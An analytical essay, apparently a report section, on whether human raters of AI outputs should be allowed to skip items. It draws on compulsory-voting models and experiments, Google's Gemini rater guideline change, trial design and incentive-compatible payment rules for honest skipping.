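Rating usually resembles the case with low voting costs. Suppose a rater compares two travel itineraries that take eight minutes to read closely and half a minute to open and click through. Rating then takes about 6 percent as much time as checking. By the rule from Meyer and Rentschler's model, a requirement would increase checking only if it made a rating at most 6 percent less likely to be pivotal. In Rohde's example with a voting cost of 0.10, full turnout makes a vote about half as likely to be pivotal. On matters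 of taste, then, these models mostly predict that a strict ban on skipping would reduce checking.

### If guesses lean one way, or raters can leave a blank

The calculations so far treat guesses as random, but raters who don't check often choose an output by its length or citations. Rohde extends her model to uninformed voters who favor one option. Under full turnout, the more strongly they favor it, the fewer people check. If all uninformed voters choose the same option, there is an equilibrium in which nobody checks, because a single informed vote cannot change the result.

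If voters know in advance that most people will prefer one option, uninformed voters do best to choose it. Full turnout then again allows an equilibrium in which no one checks, however little effort checking takes. A company could create this situation by asking people to compare a new model with an old one that everyone expects to lose. If raters follow that expectation, the new model will win whether or not its answers are better.

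Predictions also change if people can comply without picking a side. Rohde contrasts her results with a 2016 paper by Tyson, in which uninformed voters spoil their ballots. Spoiled ballots don't make anyone else's vote less likely to decide the outcome, so Tyson finds that a penalty for abstaining leads to more informed voting and better collective decisions. In *The Case for Nil Votes*, Ambrus, Greiner and Sastro likewise predict fewer uninformed votes when the ballot has an option to vote for nobody, whether or not voting is compulsory. A "can't tell" button would work the same way for raters, provided the company didn't count it as half a vote for each answer.

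### Which raters the theory fits

The theory fits people who care about the group's result and have some chance of changing it. Seven employees who vote on which chatbot their office will buy will have to use the winner, and the other six could easily split evenly, leaving one person's vote to decide. Residents on a small panel that decides how their council's chatbot should answer questions are in a similar position.

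Even then, a rater has to value a correct result fairly highly for checking to be worthwhile. At the $16 an hour that some Google raters earn, the ten minutes of lookups on the paracetamol answer cost $2.67. If a check is right 75 percent of the time and the two other people required to vote are guessing, checking raises the group's chance of a correct result by 12.5 percentage points, so it is worth doing for someone who values a correct result at more than about $21. That threshold rises to $34 with six others guessing and about $134 with a hundred.

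ChatGPT users who compare two responses may want better answers in future, but there are so many users that one rating will almost never change the outcome. On this theory, they would hardly check at all just to rate more accurately. They may still check because they need the answer, but a requirement to rate wouldn't change that need.

Contractors paid per task fit the theory poorly. If three of them rate an item and the majority counts, each has a good chance of being pivotal but gains nothing from it, because the pay is the same whether the majority is right or wrong. In Großer and Seebauer's game, removing the 200-point prize would reduce every gain from checking to zero but leave the cost. Contractors who think only of their pay won't check under either rule unless the company tests their answers or pays for accuracy. The swing voter's curse doesn't give them a reason to skip either,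 since they don't suffer from a bad result. If skipping costs them money, they'll guess even when the company allows them to skip.

Some contractors want to do the job well whether or not the vote is close, and the theory can't predict how a requirement would affect them. Jakee and Sun (2006), in *Is Compulsory Voting More Democratic?*, also set aside the chance of changing the result and treat voting as a form of expression. They argue that compelling uninterested or uninformed people to vote increases the proportion of random votes. A ban on skipping would similarly collect answers from raters who neither know nor care about an item, although contractors aren't expressing political views.

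The theory also assumes that a majority decides, whereas a reward model is trained on every rating. If 70 of 100 raters prefer A, A's best-fitting lead over B is 0.847 points on the Bradley–Terry scale. Another vote for A raises the lead by 0.014, and another vote for B lowers it by 0.033, so a rating chosen by coin flip lowers it by about 0.009 on average. An uninformed rater who wants the reward model to be accurate therefore still has a reason to skip, even though one vote can't change the majority.

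## What experiments on compulsory voting found

In laboratory experiments, people who have to vote often check more than people who may abstain, but they also cast many more uninformed votes. Field experiments have had mixed results on whether pressure to vote makes people better informed. All of this evidence concerns voters, so a company can only find out what a ban on skipping does to its own raters by running a trial. The voting experiments can help it design one.

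### More checks and many more guesses

Großer and Seebauer had 220 students at the University of Cologne play the voting game analysed above, in groups of three or seven. A check had the same cost and accuracy as in the calculations, and the 200-point prize for each member was worth €0.25. Each student played 30 rounds in which members could abstain and 30 in which they had to vote, with new groups in every round. Half the students started with voluntary voting and half with required voting.

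| Group size and rule | Members who checked | Uninformed votes, as a share of all decisions | Informed share of votes cast | Group right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three, voluntary | 35% | 25% | 58% | 62% |
| Three, required | 47% | 53% | 47% | 69% |
| Seven, voluntary | 27% | 29% | 48% | 66% |
| Seven, required | 38% | 62% | 38% | 69% |

The informed share of votes cast is calculated from the published fractions. Students in both group sizes checked more when voting was required, and both differences were statistically significant. The tests were one-tailed, meaning they covered a difference in only one direction, which makes significance easier to reach.

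The requirement also raised the share of correct decisions in groups of three from 62.0 to 68.8 percent, a significant difference. Even after paying for the extra checks, members earned about 10 points more per round. In groups of seven, the rise from 66.0 to 69.0 percent could be due to chance.

For every 100 decisions in groups of three, the voting requirement added about 12 checks and 28 uninformed votes. So the number of informed votes rose, but their share of all votes fell.

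Some of the guesses changed the result, more often for the worse. When voting was compulsory, they turned a win for the right answer into a loss in 7.4 percent of votes in groups of three and 13.3 percent in groups of seven. They turned a loss into a win in 1.9 and 3.5 percent of votes, respectively.

When voting was voluntary, about 40 percent of uninformed students guessed instead of abstaining, although this lowered their own expected earnings. More than half of the students did so at least once. If every uninformed student had abstained, voluntary groups of seven would have been right about 74 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for required groups. Voluntary groups of three would have been right about 65 percent of the time, still slightly below required groups. These figures assume that students would have checked just as often.

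Großer and Seebauer offer several possible reasons for these votes. Some students may not have realised that a random vote can hurt the group. Others may have known this but voted anyway, because they took pride in voting or because abstaining would have shown the group that they hadn't checked. Raters could similarly worry that a manager will take a skip as a sign of laziness.

The result for groups of three is less certain than it looks from the averages. In the first 30 rounds, when nobody had yet played under the other rule, groups of three with required voting did not check significantly more than those with voluntary voting. The difference appeared in the second 30 rounds. In groups of seven, the difference was significant in both halves.

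### Why students checked more than the theory predicts

The students checked more than the standard equilibrium predicts in all four conditions. This was clearest when they had to vote, because the equilibrium then predicts no checking at all.

Großer and Seebauer attribute the excess to mistakes. With the corrected formula, their model, which allows for mistakes, matches the checking rate in required groups of three, but required groups of seven checked more than the 30 percent it predicts.

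Some students may instead have checked for the good of the group, which would have earned the most if everybody had checked. The paper argues against this explanation because cooperative people should check more often than the equilibrium rate, and required groups of three checked less often than the paper's second equilibrium of 61.5 percent. But that equilibrium results from the weighting error described earlier. With the error corrected, all four observed rates are above equilibrium. Either mistakes or cooperation would produce that pattern, so it can't be used to distinguish between them.

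Checking tended to decline over the 30 rounds in all four conditions. The decline also fits both explanations, since students may have learned that checks were rarely worth buying, or grown tired of paying for checks that benefited others. Either way, a rise in checking during the first hour of a new rule may not last.

The students also paid some attention to whether their votes would matter. In groups where voting was required, students who hadn't checked in one round were less likely to check in the next if most of the other members had just voted for the right answer. Raters usually don't see each other's ratings, so they would have to guess whether their own makes a difference.

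Habit had a much larger effect. In groups of three where voting was compulsory, the paper's regression implies that when the other two members had just split, a student had an 84 percent chance of checking if they had checked in the previous round and a 16 percent chance if they hadn't. A few habitual checkers may therefore account for much of the checking in a group.

### When information is cheap and when it is expensive

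Meyer and Rentschler tested a game in which, unlike in the Cologne experiment, people's interests differed and voting cost something. They ran 24 sessions at Utah State University, each with 15 students who played 50 rounds in groups of five. In every round, each student got a random position between 1 and 100. One of the two voting options led to a policy between 1 and 50 and the other to a policy between 51 and 100, but only students who paid for information could tell which was which.

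Students earned 100 points minus the distance between their position and the winning policy, and minus any costs. The result of the vote could therefore greatly change the earnings of a student at position 95 but hardly affected those of a student at 52. As the theory predicts, students with extreme positions bought information more often, although many with moderate positions bought it too.

A vote cost 2 points. Information cost 3 points in one half of each session and either 9 or 15 in the other half. Students could abstain in 12 of the sessions and had to vote in the other 12.

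| Cost of information | Cost of a vote relative to information | Checking when voting was required | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 67% | Higher | 0.02 |
| 9 points | 22% | No significant difference | 0.52 |
| 15 points | 13% | Lower | 0.007 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the rule had no effect. These tests were two-tailed, so a difference in either direction could have counted as significant.

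The requirement may have had an effect at a cost of 9 points that the experiment was too small to detect. The researchers' preferred model predicts a small difference at that cost, and they calculated that detecting it would have required a sample orders of magnitude larger.

The standard theory had predicted that the requirement would already reduce checking at a cost of 9 points, but the first results didn't show this. A model that allows for mistakes fitted the data better and predicted that the reversal would come at a higher cost, so the researchers added sessions at 15 points and found it. Because the prediction came before the new data, the high-cost result is more convincing than a pattern noticed afterwards, but it comes from six sessions under each rule at one university.

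The reversal happened because students who had to vote bought less information when it cost 15 points instead of 9, while students who could abstain bought about as much as before. The researchers attribute this difference to a vote's greater chance of deciding the outcome when others can abstain.

Between 15 and 20 percent of uninformed students who could abstain voted anyway, although voting cost them 2 points and gave them no expected benefit. That is about half the rate in Cologne, where voting was free. A small cost of voting may discourage guesses, but the two games differ in too many ways to conclude this from the comparison.

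### Paying people to vote and fining them for staying home

Milner, Loewen and Hicks (2007), in *The Paradox of Compulsory Voting*, tested whether a financial reason to vote leads people to learn about politics. They offered students at a Montreal college $25 for completing two surveys, one at the start and one at the end of the campaign for the March 2007 Quebec election. A randomly chosen group also had to vote to receive the money, and the election authority confirmed who had voted. The final sample had 66 students in this group and 55 in the control group.

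Students who had to vote and students in the control group both answered about four in ten of the knowledge questions correctly, and the two groups discussed politics about equally often. Students who had to vote followed the news 2.43 days a week on average, compared with 2.05 in the control group. That difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07), and it came from students who had expected to vote anyway.

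The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, because with groups of 55 and 66 people it could reliably detect only a difference of about half a standard deviation or more. A requirement should most affect students who had not expected to vote or had been unsure, but only 22 of the 121 students were in this group. The researchers doubt that sample size explains the lack of an effect among them, but 22 people are too few to support that view.

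Another problem is that the researchers dropped students in the payment group if the authority couldn't confirm their votes, but kept students in the control group whether or not they had voted. Students who had planned to vote knew more about politics, so this should have made the payment group look better informed. It didn't, which makes the result on knowledge more convincing. But the same selection could explain the small difference in news habits.

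*If You Mobilize Them, They Will Become Informed* (Shineman, 2018) reaches the opposite conclusion, based on a field experiment that combined a panel survey with an intensive effort to get people to vote. It argues that people who expect to vote have more reason to learn about politics, so raising turnout need not lower the quality of votes. The experiment included a payment for voting, according to *How Effective Are Monetary Incentives to Vote?* (León Ciliotta, Martinez and Gonzales, 2019). Intensive mobilization involves more than a requirement, so a company that wanted to imitate it would have to encourage and help its raters as well as remove the skip button.

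In a blog post written as a doctoral student, Shineman also pointed out that the name "compulsory voting" is misleading. Because ballots are secret, governments can penalise people for not casting a ballot but not for leaving it blank. In theory, uninformed people should hand in blank ballots, so compulsion need not increase uninformed voting.

Evidence from Peru supports part of this argument. Peru fines people who don't vote, and a reform in 2006 cut the fine by different amounts in different districts. León Ciliotta and colleagues compared these districts over time and estimated that raising the fine by 10 soles, about $3, raises turnout by 0.5 percentage points on average. In the first round of presidential elections, the same increase raised blank and invalid votes by 0.37 percentage points of registered voters. This was 86 percent of the effect on turnout in those elections, so most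 of the extra votes were blank or invalid. Raters who are required to take part would have to pick an answer if the rating screen had no "can't tell" button.

The study also found that after the reform, people in Peru searched Google more often for information about the fine. The searches show interest in the penalty, but they don't show that people learned more about the candidates. Raters may likewise respond to a new rule by finding out how the company enforces it.

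In Peru, the obligation to vote affected turnout more than the size of the fine did. Voting stops being compulsory at age 70, and turnout falls by almost 20 percentage points by age 72. León Ciliotta and colleagues estimate that abolishing the fine but keeping the obligation would reduce turnout by only 18 percent as much as ending the obligation. A company's rule against skipping could similarly change what raters do even if the penalty is small.

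PsyPost's *Forcing people to vote doesn't make them more engaged citizens, study finds* reports another negative result, from the political scientists Stiers and Singh, and describes earlier research as highly mixed. The studies used different kinds of pressure and measured different things, so some disagreement is unsurprising. But none of them gives a company good reason to expect raters to check more just because they must answer.

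### When people ask for the vote

People may take more care over a task they asked for than over one imposed on them. Mechtenberg and Tyran (2016), in *Voter Motivation and the Quality of Democratic Choice*, tested this with 168 students in Vienna. Groups of seven chose one of two companies for a construction project. If the group chose the better company, every member earned €25 in the round that counted for payment. Members could pay €0.10, €0.90 or €1.70 for information that was right 60 percent of the time.

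In half the groups, an automated "mayor" made the choice unless at least four members signed a petition for a vote. In the other groups, the researchers imposed whatever procedure a matched petition group had chosen. Members bought information 79 percent of the time after asking for the vote and 65 percent of the time when the vote was imposed. The difference was between 13 and 16 percentage points at each price. The researchers estimated that it was about as large as the effect of cutting the price from the middle level to the lowest.

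Every petition succeeded when the mayor was right only 60 percent of the time, so keen groups did not simply select themselves into voting. Mechtenberg and Tyran attribute the difference to what members expected of each other. Members learned from a successful petition that most of the group wanted to vote, so they expected others to buy information and became more willing to buy it themselves. This suggests that cooperation, as well as mistakes, helps explain why people check more than the standard theory predicts.

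Members could abstain in both halves of the experiment, so "imposed" refers to the method of decision, not an obligation to vote. A closer parallel for raters would let them choose between two kinds of work and test whether they check more on the kind they chose. If nearly all chose the same kind, self-selection couldn't explain much of any difference in checking.

Uninformed votes made up about 10 percent of decisions, compared with 29 percent in the voluntary groups of seven in Cologne. The researchers suggest that the realistic story made the task easier to understand, and that members learned to coordinate because they stayed in the same group. They also gave people who abstained an unpaid quiz so that nobody would vote just to avoid boredom. If a rating tool makes people wait after they skip an item, some raters may guess just to have something to do.

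### What carries over to raters

The increase in uninformed votes is the result most likely to carry over to rating AI outputs. When raters can't skip, those who would have skipped must either check or guess, and in the Cologne experiment guesses rose by more than twice as much as checks. The effect on AI training data may be worse than the effect on group decisions in Cologne, because the guesses there were nearly random, split 54 to 46 percent between the two colors, whereas raters who don't check may favor longer answers or those with more citations.

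The increase in checking is less likely to carry over to raters, especially contractors paid per task. Students in Cologne and Utah earned more if the right option won. These contractors are more like the Montreal students, who got $25 for voting whether or not they learned anything first.

A requirement is also less likely to increase checking when checking takes much more effort than rating. In Meyer and Rentschler's high-cost condition, where the requirement reduced checking, a vote cost 13 percent as much as information. For the two travel itineraries, rating took only about 6 percent as much effort as checking, so a requirement is probably even less likely to increase checking when raters judge by taste. An increase is more likely in tasks with quick checks, such as running two functions at the press of a button.

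Checking in the laboratory is also easier than checking AI outputs. The students clicked, paid a few cents and received the information at once, and nobody could do this badly. Raters have to read and concentrate, and may do so for hundreds of items a week. As they tire, each check takes more effort, so a requirement could increase checking early in a shift and reduce it later. The decline in Cologne doesn't measure this fatigue, because buying a signal took as little effort in the last round as in the first.

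Requiring people to vote may also change how they use what they know. In *Compulsory versus Voluntary Voting* (Bhattacharya, Duffy and Kim, 2014), participants who had to vote sometimes voted against their own information, as the theory predicted for that game. The Cologne students almost always voted in line with theirs. A company should therefore measure both whether raters check and whether their ratings agree with what they found.

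### A trial with AI raters

To test a ban on skipping, a company can randomly assign raters to a required group, which must answer every item, or an optional group, which has a skip button. Everything else should be the same, including the items, guidelines, time limits and pay. Skipping should not reduce a rater's pay and should lead straight to the next item, because otherwise the optional group is under pressure to answer too. Each rater should work under only one rule, since the order of the rules affected checking in the Cologne groups of three.

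The rating tool should record checks directly. For the median item, it could have a button that runs both functions on several lists, including one with an even number of values. For the paracetamol item, it could have a link to the official dosage leaflet. The tool would log whether the rater used the button or link before answering. To find out whether raters also read the results or the leaflet, the company can ask a few questions after the last item, such as what function B returned for 1, 2, 3 and 4. Asking earlier would prompt raters to check.

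Some raters will check outside the tool, for example in their own code editor, so the log will miss some checks. This is a problem mainly if one group does it more than the other, and the company can ask raters about that at the end. The company should tell both groups in the same words that the tool records their activity, but not that the trial is about checking. The Montreal researchers similarly said their surveys were about "youth attitudes" and told the control group nothing about having to vote.

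Every item in the trial should have a known answer, and the worse response should often be the longer or better-cited one, so that the company can see whether the additional guesses favor length or citations. Items should also vary in how long they take to check, because Meyer and Rentschler found opposite effects at low and high costs.

Comparing only the accuracy of submitted ratings would be misleading, because raters in the optional group can skip the hardest items. Suppose each group gets 100 items. The required group submits 100 ratings, 70 of them right, and the optional group submits 60, 48 of them right. The optional group is more accurate, at 80 percent versus 70 percent, but the required group produces 22 more correct ratings and 18 more wrong ones. The company should report checks, correct ratings, wrong ratings and time spent, all per item assigned.

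The number of raters needed depends on how large an effect the company wants to detect. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of raters who check in the two groups, the number required in each group is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5 percent level. The value 0.84 gives the trial 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is really that large. To detect a rise in checking from 35 to 47 percent, as in the Cologne groups of three, the company needs

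$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.35 \times 0.65 + 0.47 \times 0.53)}{0.12^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.4766}{0.0144} \approx 260$$

That makes 520 raters in total if each contributes one observation. Detecting a rise half as large, from 35 to 41 percent, would take more than 1,000 raters in each group.

Giving each rater more items reduces the number of raters needed, but not by as much as one might expect, because people who check one item tend to check the next. If each rater does $m$ items and $\rho$ is the correlation between two items done by the same rater, the number needed in each group becomes

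$$n_m = 260 \times \frac{1 + (m-1)\rho}{m}$$

With 20 items per rater and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 137 raters. Even with unlimited items, it would be 130. A small pilot can estimate the correlation. The company must also account for the correlation in its analysis, for instance by comparing each rater's average, because treating 20 items from one person as 20 independent observations would make chance differences look significant.

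More items are still useful because they show whether an effect lasts. The trial should cover at least a full shift, and the company should compare checking in the first and second halves.

Before starting, the company should fix the number of raters and choose one main measure. It should also analyse all raters in the group to which it assigned them, including those who quit partway through. If careless raters leave the required group because they dislike the rule, and the company analyses only those who stay, the requirement will seem to have increased checking.

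A company with fewer raters can still measure how much guessing a requirement adds. In the Cologne groups of three, uninformed votes rose from 25 to 53 percent of decisions. By the same formula, a company needs about 44 raters in each comparison group to detect a rise that large in uninformed ratings.

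## Deciding whether raters may skip an item

In December 2024, Google stopped letting contractors who rate its Gemini chatbot skip questions they weren't qualified to judge. TechCrunch, a technology news site, saw the internal guidelines and broke the story, and Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* repeats their wording. Under the old guidelines, raters at GlobalLogic who lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" were supposed to skip the task. The new version reads, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters must "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they don't know the field.

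Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area* reports that raters may still skip an item if it is missing something essential, such as the whole response, or contains harmful content that requires special consent forms. Neither exception covers Techzine's example of a rater with no scientific background who gets a niche question about cardiology. One rater objected that skipping an item was meant "to increase accuracy by giving it to someone better."

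Google spokesperson Shira McNamara replied that raters give feedback on style and format as well as accuracy, in a statement printed in Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024). A spokesperson told Engadget that the change needn't affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters are asked only about the parts they understand.

That is a fair defence if Google scores accuracy and presentation separately. If it combines the scores, the rule favours answers that look good. In the median example, a rater who can't read Python can still see that the faulty function has the clearer explanation, so a rater who judged only the parts they understood would prefer the wrong answer.

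In later news, Sakshi Post's *Google lays off over 200 AI contractors* relays a September 2025 WIRED report that the layoffs included GlobalLogic's "super raters," many of whom reportedly held master's degrees or doctorates. Losing them would leave fewer people to take on difficult items. The report doesn't mention the skipping rule, so it is unclear whether the rule still applies.

### What guesses cost

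Suppose a company gives an item with one correct answer to three raters and uses the majority answer. One rater has checked the item and is right 75 percent of the time. If the other two skip, the group is also right 75 percent of the time.

If the other two have to answer and guess at random, they disagree half the time, and the informed rater decides. The other half of the time they agree, and their shared guess wins whatever the informed rater says. The group is then right with probability

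$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.75 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.5 = 0.625$$

This is the swing voter's curse again. A no-skip rule could make up for the loss by getting more raters to check. If each of the three checks with probability $q$ and otherwise guesses, each is right with probability

$$s = 0.75q + 0.5(1-q) = 0.5 + 0.25q$$

The majority is right if all three raters are right or exactly two are, which has probability

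$$s^3 + 3s^2(1-s) = 3s^2 - 2s^3$$

Setting this equal to 0.75 gives $s \approx 0.6736$, and therefore

$$q = \frac{0.6736 - 0.5}{0.25} \approx 0.69$$

So each rater would have to check about 69 percent of the time, an average of 2.1 checks per item, to reach the accuracy that one check gives when the other raters skip.

This comparison favors allowing skips because it assumes that exactly one rater checks whenever skipping is allowed. If each rater instead checks a third of the time and otherwise skips, some items get no check, and the group is right 68 percent of the time. A no-skip rule does as well if each rater checks about 49 percent of the time. Required groups of three in the Cologne experiment checked at close to that rate and chose better than voluntary groups. Many uninformed students in the voluntary groups guessed anyway, and a skip button helps only if uninformed raters use it.

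The no-skip rule does much worse when appearances mislead people. If raters who don't check pick the right answer only 30 percent of the time, one informed rater and two uninformed ones are right with probability

$$0.75\,(1 - 0.7^2) + 0.25 \times 0.3^2 = 0.405$$

The company would do better by flipping a coin. Each rater would have to check 83 percent of the time for the company to get back to 75 percent.

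### The case against free skipping

Raters who can skip without penalty will tend to skip the items that take longest to check, and those are often the items the company most needs rated. If three raters each independently skip 80 percent of the hard items, about half of those items ($0.8^3 = 0.512$) get no rating.

Skipped questions can distort an evaluation. Suppose a chatbot answers 90 percent of 80 ordinary questions correctly but only half of 20 medical ones, so its true score is 82 percent. If raters skip all the medical questions, the company will measure 90 percent and may conclude that the chatbot is ready for patients.

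Skipping also changes whose judgment counts. On a question about whether a joke is offensive, the people who answer may be those with the strongest views, or those who didn't notice that the question was difficult. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. This gives some idea of how much skipping can matter, but the size of the effect could be quite different because raters who skip remove themselves, whereas the researchers chose whom to remove.

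Raters may also skip items to avoid effort. A rater who presses "outside my expertise" on the paracetamol item may have no medical knowledge, or may not have felt like opening the dosage leaflet. If the company pays in full for skips, pressing the button all day is the easiest way to earn the wage. If it pays nothing, honest raters are not paid for the time they spend reading items they decline. Paying for the reading time is a reasonable compromise. At $16 an hour, a rater would earn 40 cents for the minute and a half it takes to read the paracetamol answer, compared with $3.60 for a full rating.

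### Offering a blank answer

A company can require a response to every item and still let raters say they don't know. Ambrus and colleagues tested the voting equivalent with students at the University of New South Wales, who voted once, on paper ballots, in groups of six. Three members of each group got a hint that was right 90 percent of the time, and the other three got none. Each member earned $15 if the group chose correctly and $5 if it didn't. Casting a ballot cost 20 cents, and in the compulsory sessions abstaining cost $5.

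In half the sessions, the ballot included a nil vote, an explicit option to support neither candidate. In every session, students could spoil their ballots, for example by handing them in unmarked. The table shows what the students without hints did.

| Rule and ballot | Voted for a candidate | Abstained | Cast a nil vote | Spoiled the ballot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary, no nil option | 55% | 45% | n/a | 0% |
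| Voluntary, nil option | 33% | 45% | 21% | 0% |
| Compulsory, no nil option | 86% | 0% | n/a | 14% |
| Compulsory, nil option | 58% | 3% | 39% | 0% |

When voting was compulsory, the nil option cut the share of uninformed students who voted for a candidate from 86 to 58 percent (p = 0.017). The drop under voluntary voting was less certain (p = 0.136), with only 33 uninformed students in each condition. The option had almost no effect on abstention, so nil votes came from people who would otherwise have guessed or spoiled their ballots.

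The experiment didn't measure whether groups chose better as a result, but the researchers' model gives an estimate. If informed students follow their hints, the shares in the table imply that compulsory groups would be right about 88 percent of the time without the nil option and 91 percent with it. They would be right about 97 percent of the time if no uninformed student voted for a candidate.

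Most uninformed students who had to vote still guessed, even though the ballot let them avoid choosing a candidate. Ambrus and colleagues explain this by supposing that people differ in what they regard as a proper vote. They estimate that 45 percent of people are uncomfortable doing anything except choosing a candidate. Another 15 percent would cast a nil vote but dislike abstaining or spoiling a ballot, 26 percent object only to spoiling a ballot, and 14 percent don't mind any of these. If this explanation is right, the wording of a blank answer matters. Raters may be more willing to press "can't tell from the sources" than "skip" because it sounds like a finding.

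None of the students with hints cast a nil vote, which is encouraging. But they were given their information, so the experiment can't show whether the option to leave an answer blank tempts people who would otherwise have checked. A rater who faces ten minutes of lookups has a stronger reason to skip the item than a student who already has a hint.

Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option dramatically changed the distribution of answers. Some of the answers that disappeared presumably came from people who had no real opinion but wanted to be cooperative or avoid looking ignorant. Others may have come from people who had a view but chose "I don't know" when it was available because it was easier.

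The company can make that harder by looking into blank answers. For their dataset on privacy, Tamber and colleagues reviewed by hand every rating marked "unsure" and dropped those they confirmed. Their raters also had to write a reason for every item, so "unsure" saved them little work. A larger project couldn't review every blank, but it could review a sample and ask raters to choose between "I checked and can't tell," "I don't know this subject" and "the two are equally good." Better sources might settle an item that raters checked but couldn't decide, and a specialist might settle one they didn't understand, but if the two outputs are equally good, there is nothing more to find out.

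### Partial ratings, referrals and limits

Google's instruction to rate only the parts a rater understands can work if the form has a separate field for each part. On the paracetamol item, a rater without medical knowledge could score clarity and layout and leave accuracy blank. If the form has only one overall score, the rater has to enter something like 5 out of 7 and attach a note. The four-part record used for training has no place for the note, so a preference derived from that 5 would look the same as one derived from a pharmacist's.

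A confidence rating keeps information that a blank would throw away. A rater who is 60 percent sure knows something, though not much. If raters judge independently and their stated confidence $p$ is accurate, the company can weight each vote by

$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A vote from someone who is 90 percent sure then gets a weight of 2.2, which is more than the combined weight of five votes from people who are 60 percent sure, at 0.4 each. A pure guess gets zero. But raters misled by a long, well-cited answer may be confident and wrong, so the company should compare stated confidence with results on golden questions before using it to weight votes.

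A skip can also send the item to a specialist, which is what the Gemini rater thought skipping was for. This answers the complaint that hard items go unrated. Specialists can also report items that didn't need them, which exposes raters who refer items to save effort. Referral isn't necessarily expensive. An ordinary rater needs 13.5 minutes for the paracetamol answer, mostly for lookups. If a pharmacist can settle all five claims in two minutes, the whole rating takes the pharmacist 5.5 minutes. Even with 40 cents added for the first rater's reading, referral is cheaper if the pharmacist earns less than about $35 an hour. Above that rate it costs more, but the company is also more likely to get a correct rating.

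The company could instead limit the number of skips. A limit is easy to enforce, but it can be too tight for honest raters even when it seems generous. Suppose a rater has a 5 percent chance of being unable to judge any given item, and the company allows five skips per 100 items. Raters will need five skips on average, but about 38 percent will need more and have to guess. With a limit of ten, only about 1 percent will run out, but raters with skips to spare can use them to avoid tedious items. The company would do better to review the work of anyone who skips more than ten items, without forcing them to guess on the rest.

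### Paying for an honest skip

Raters who earn money for each answer have a reason to guess, whatever buttons the screen offers. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, devised a payment rule that removes this reason. The company chooses a confidence threshold $T$ and wants raters to answer when they are more than $T$ sure and skip otherwise. It mixes $G$ golden questions in with the ordinary items and pays

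$$P_{\min} + (P_{\max} - P_{\min})\,T^G\,\alpha_1\alpha_2\cdots\alpha_G$$

$P_{\min}$ and $P_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest payments. Each $\alpha$ is the score on one golden question: $1/T$ for a right answer, 1 for a skip and 0 for a wrong answer. In Shah and Zhou's example, $T$ is one half, there are three golden questions, and the payment ranges from 0 to 80 cents. Raters learn that the reward starts at 10 cents, doubles with each right answer, and drops to zero if any answer is wrong.

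The rule works because of what an answer does to a rater's expected bonus. Someone who is sure of an answer with probability $p$ and gives it multiplies the expected bonus by

$$p \times \frac{1}{T} + (1-p)\times 0 = \frac{p}{T}$$

while a skip multiplies it by one. Answering therefore pays only when $p$ is greater than $T$. Raters don't know which items are golden, so they should treat every item this way.

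Wiping out the bonus for one mistake seems harsh, but Shah and Zhou prove that no other rule does the job if the company also refuses to pay a bonus to someone who gets every attempted golden question wrong. A rater who is exactly $T$ sure must expect the same from answering and skipping, so

$$T \times \text{bonus if right} + (1-T)\times\text{bonus if wrong} = \text{bonus if skipped}$$

A rater who gets one golden question wrong and skips the rest receives no bonus, by assumption. If the rater answers one of the skipped questions instead, the equation requires the bonuses for a right and a wrong answer there to average to zero. Neither can be negative, so both are zero. Repeating the argument for each skipped question shows that a single mistake always removes the bonus. When there are no mistakes, the same equation makes the bonus for a right answer $1/T$ times the bonus for a skip.

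Someone who skips everything still gets $T^G$ of the maximum bonus. The company can't avoid this, because if skipping everything earned no bonus, a rater who was unsure of every item would have nothing to lose by guessing. The amount is small compared with what simpler rules would pay. For example, a rule that adds up a separate reward for each golden question, with half as much for a skip as for a right answer, would pay someone who skipped everything 40 of the 80 cents instead of 10.

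For pairwise comparisons, a threshold of one half is useless, because a rater who picks the likelier of two answers is always at least 50 percent sure. With $T$ at 0.75, the 80-cent bonus would start at about 34 cents and rise by a third with each right answer. Guessing on everything would earn 10 cents on average, so a rater who doesn't want to check would earn more by skipping, which is what the company wants.

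The rule rewards raters for being honest about what they know, but gives them little reason to learn more. With those numbers, a rater who checks every item and is right 90 percent of the time expects about 58 cents, 25 cents more than a rater who skips everything. For a batch of 20 items, that comes to just over a cent per check. If checking made raters only 75 percent accurate, it would earn them nothing extra, because their confidence would only just reach the threshold $T$. A company that uses the rule should therefore set $T$ well below the accuracy of raters who have checked, and make the bonus large enough to pay for their time.

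Shah and Zhou also worked out a version with several levels of confidence. For example, the bonus could be set so that raters do best to skip an item when they are below 60 percent confidence, answer "fairly sure" between 60 and 85 percent, and answer "sure" above that. Under one such scheme, "sure" multiplies the bonus by 1.43 if the answer is right and by zero if it is wrong, while "fairly sure" multiplies it by 1.34 if right and 0.49 if wrong. A rater who makes an honest mistake loses the whole bonus only if they said "sure."

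The researchers tried both versions on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They ran nine tasks, including labelling images and transcribing speech. Each task had 35 workers under the skip rule, 35 under the confidence rule, and 35 who earned a fixed amount per correct answer and couldn't skip. Workers under the new rules made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted, and total pay was similar or lower in most tasks.

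Skipping left fewer answers to combine, so Shah and Zhou also took majority votes among three to eleven workers on the five multiple-choice tasks. The skip rule gave fewer wrong results in most cases, and often cut errors by half or more. They call the experiments preliminary because workers used the rules only briefly and for small sums. The experiments introduced the skip button and the payment rule together, so some of the improvement may have come from the button alone. The method also needs questions with known answers, so it can't be used to separate honest skips from lazy ones when raters are asked which of two poems is better.

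### Choosing a rule

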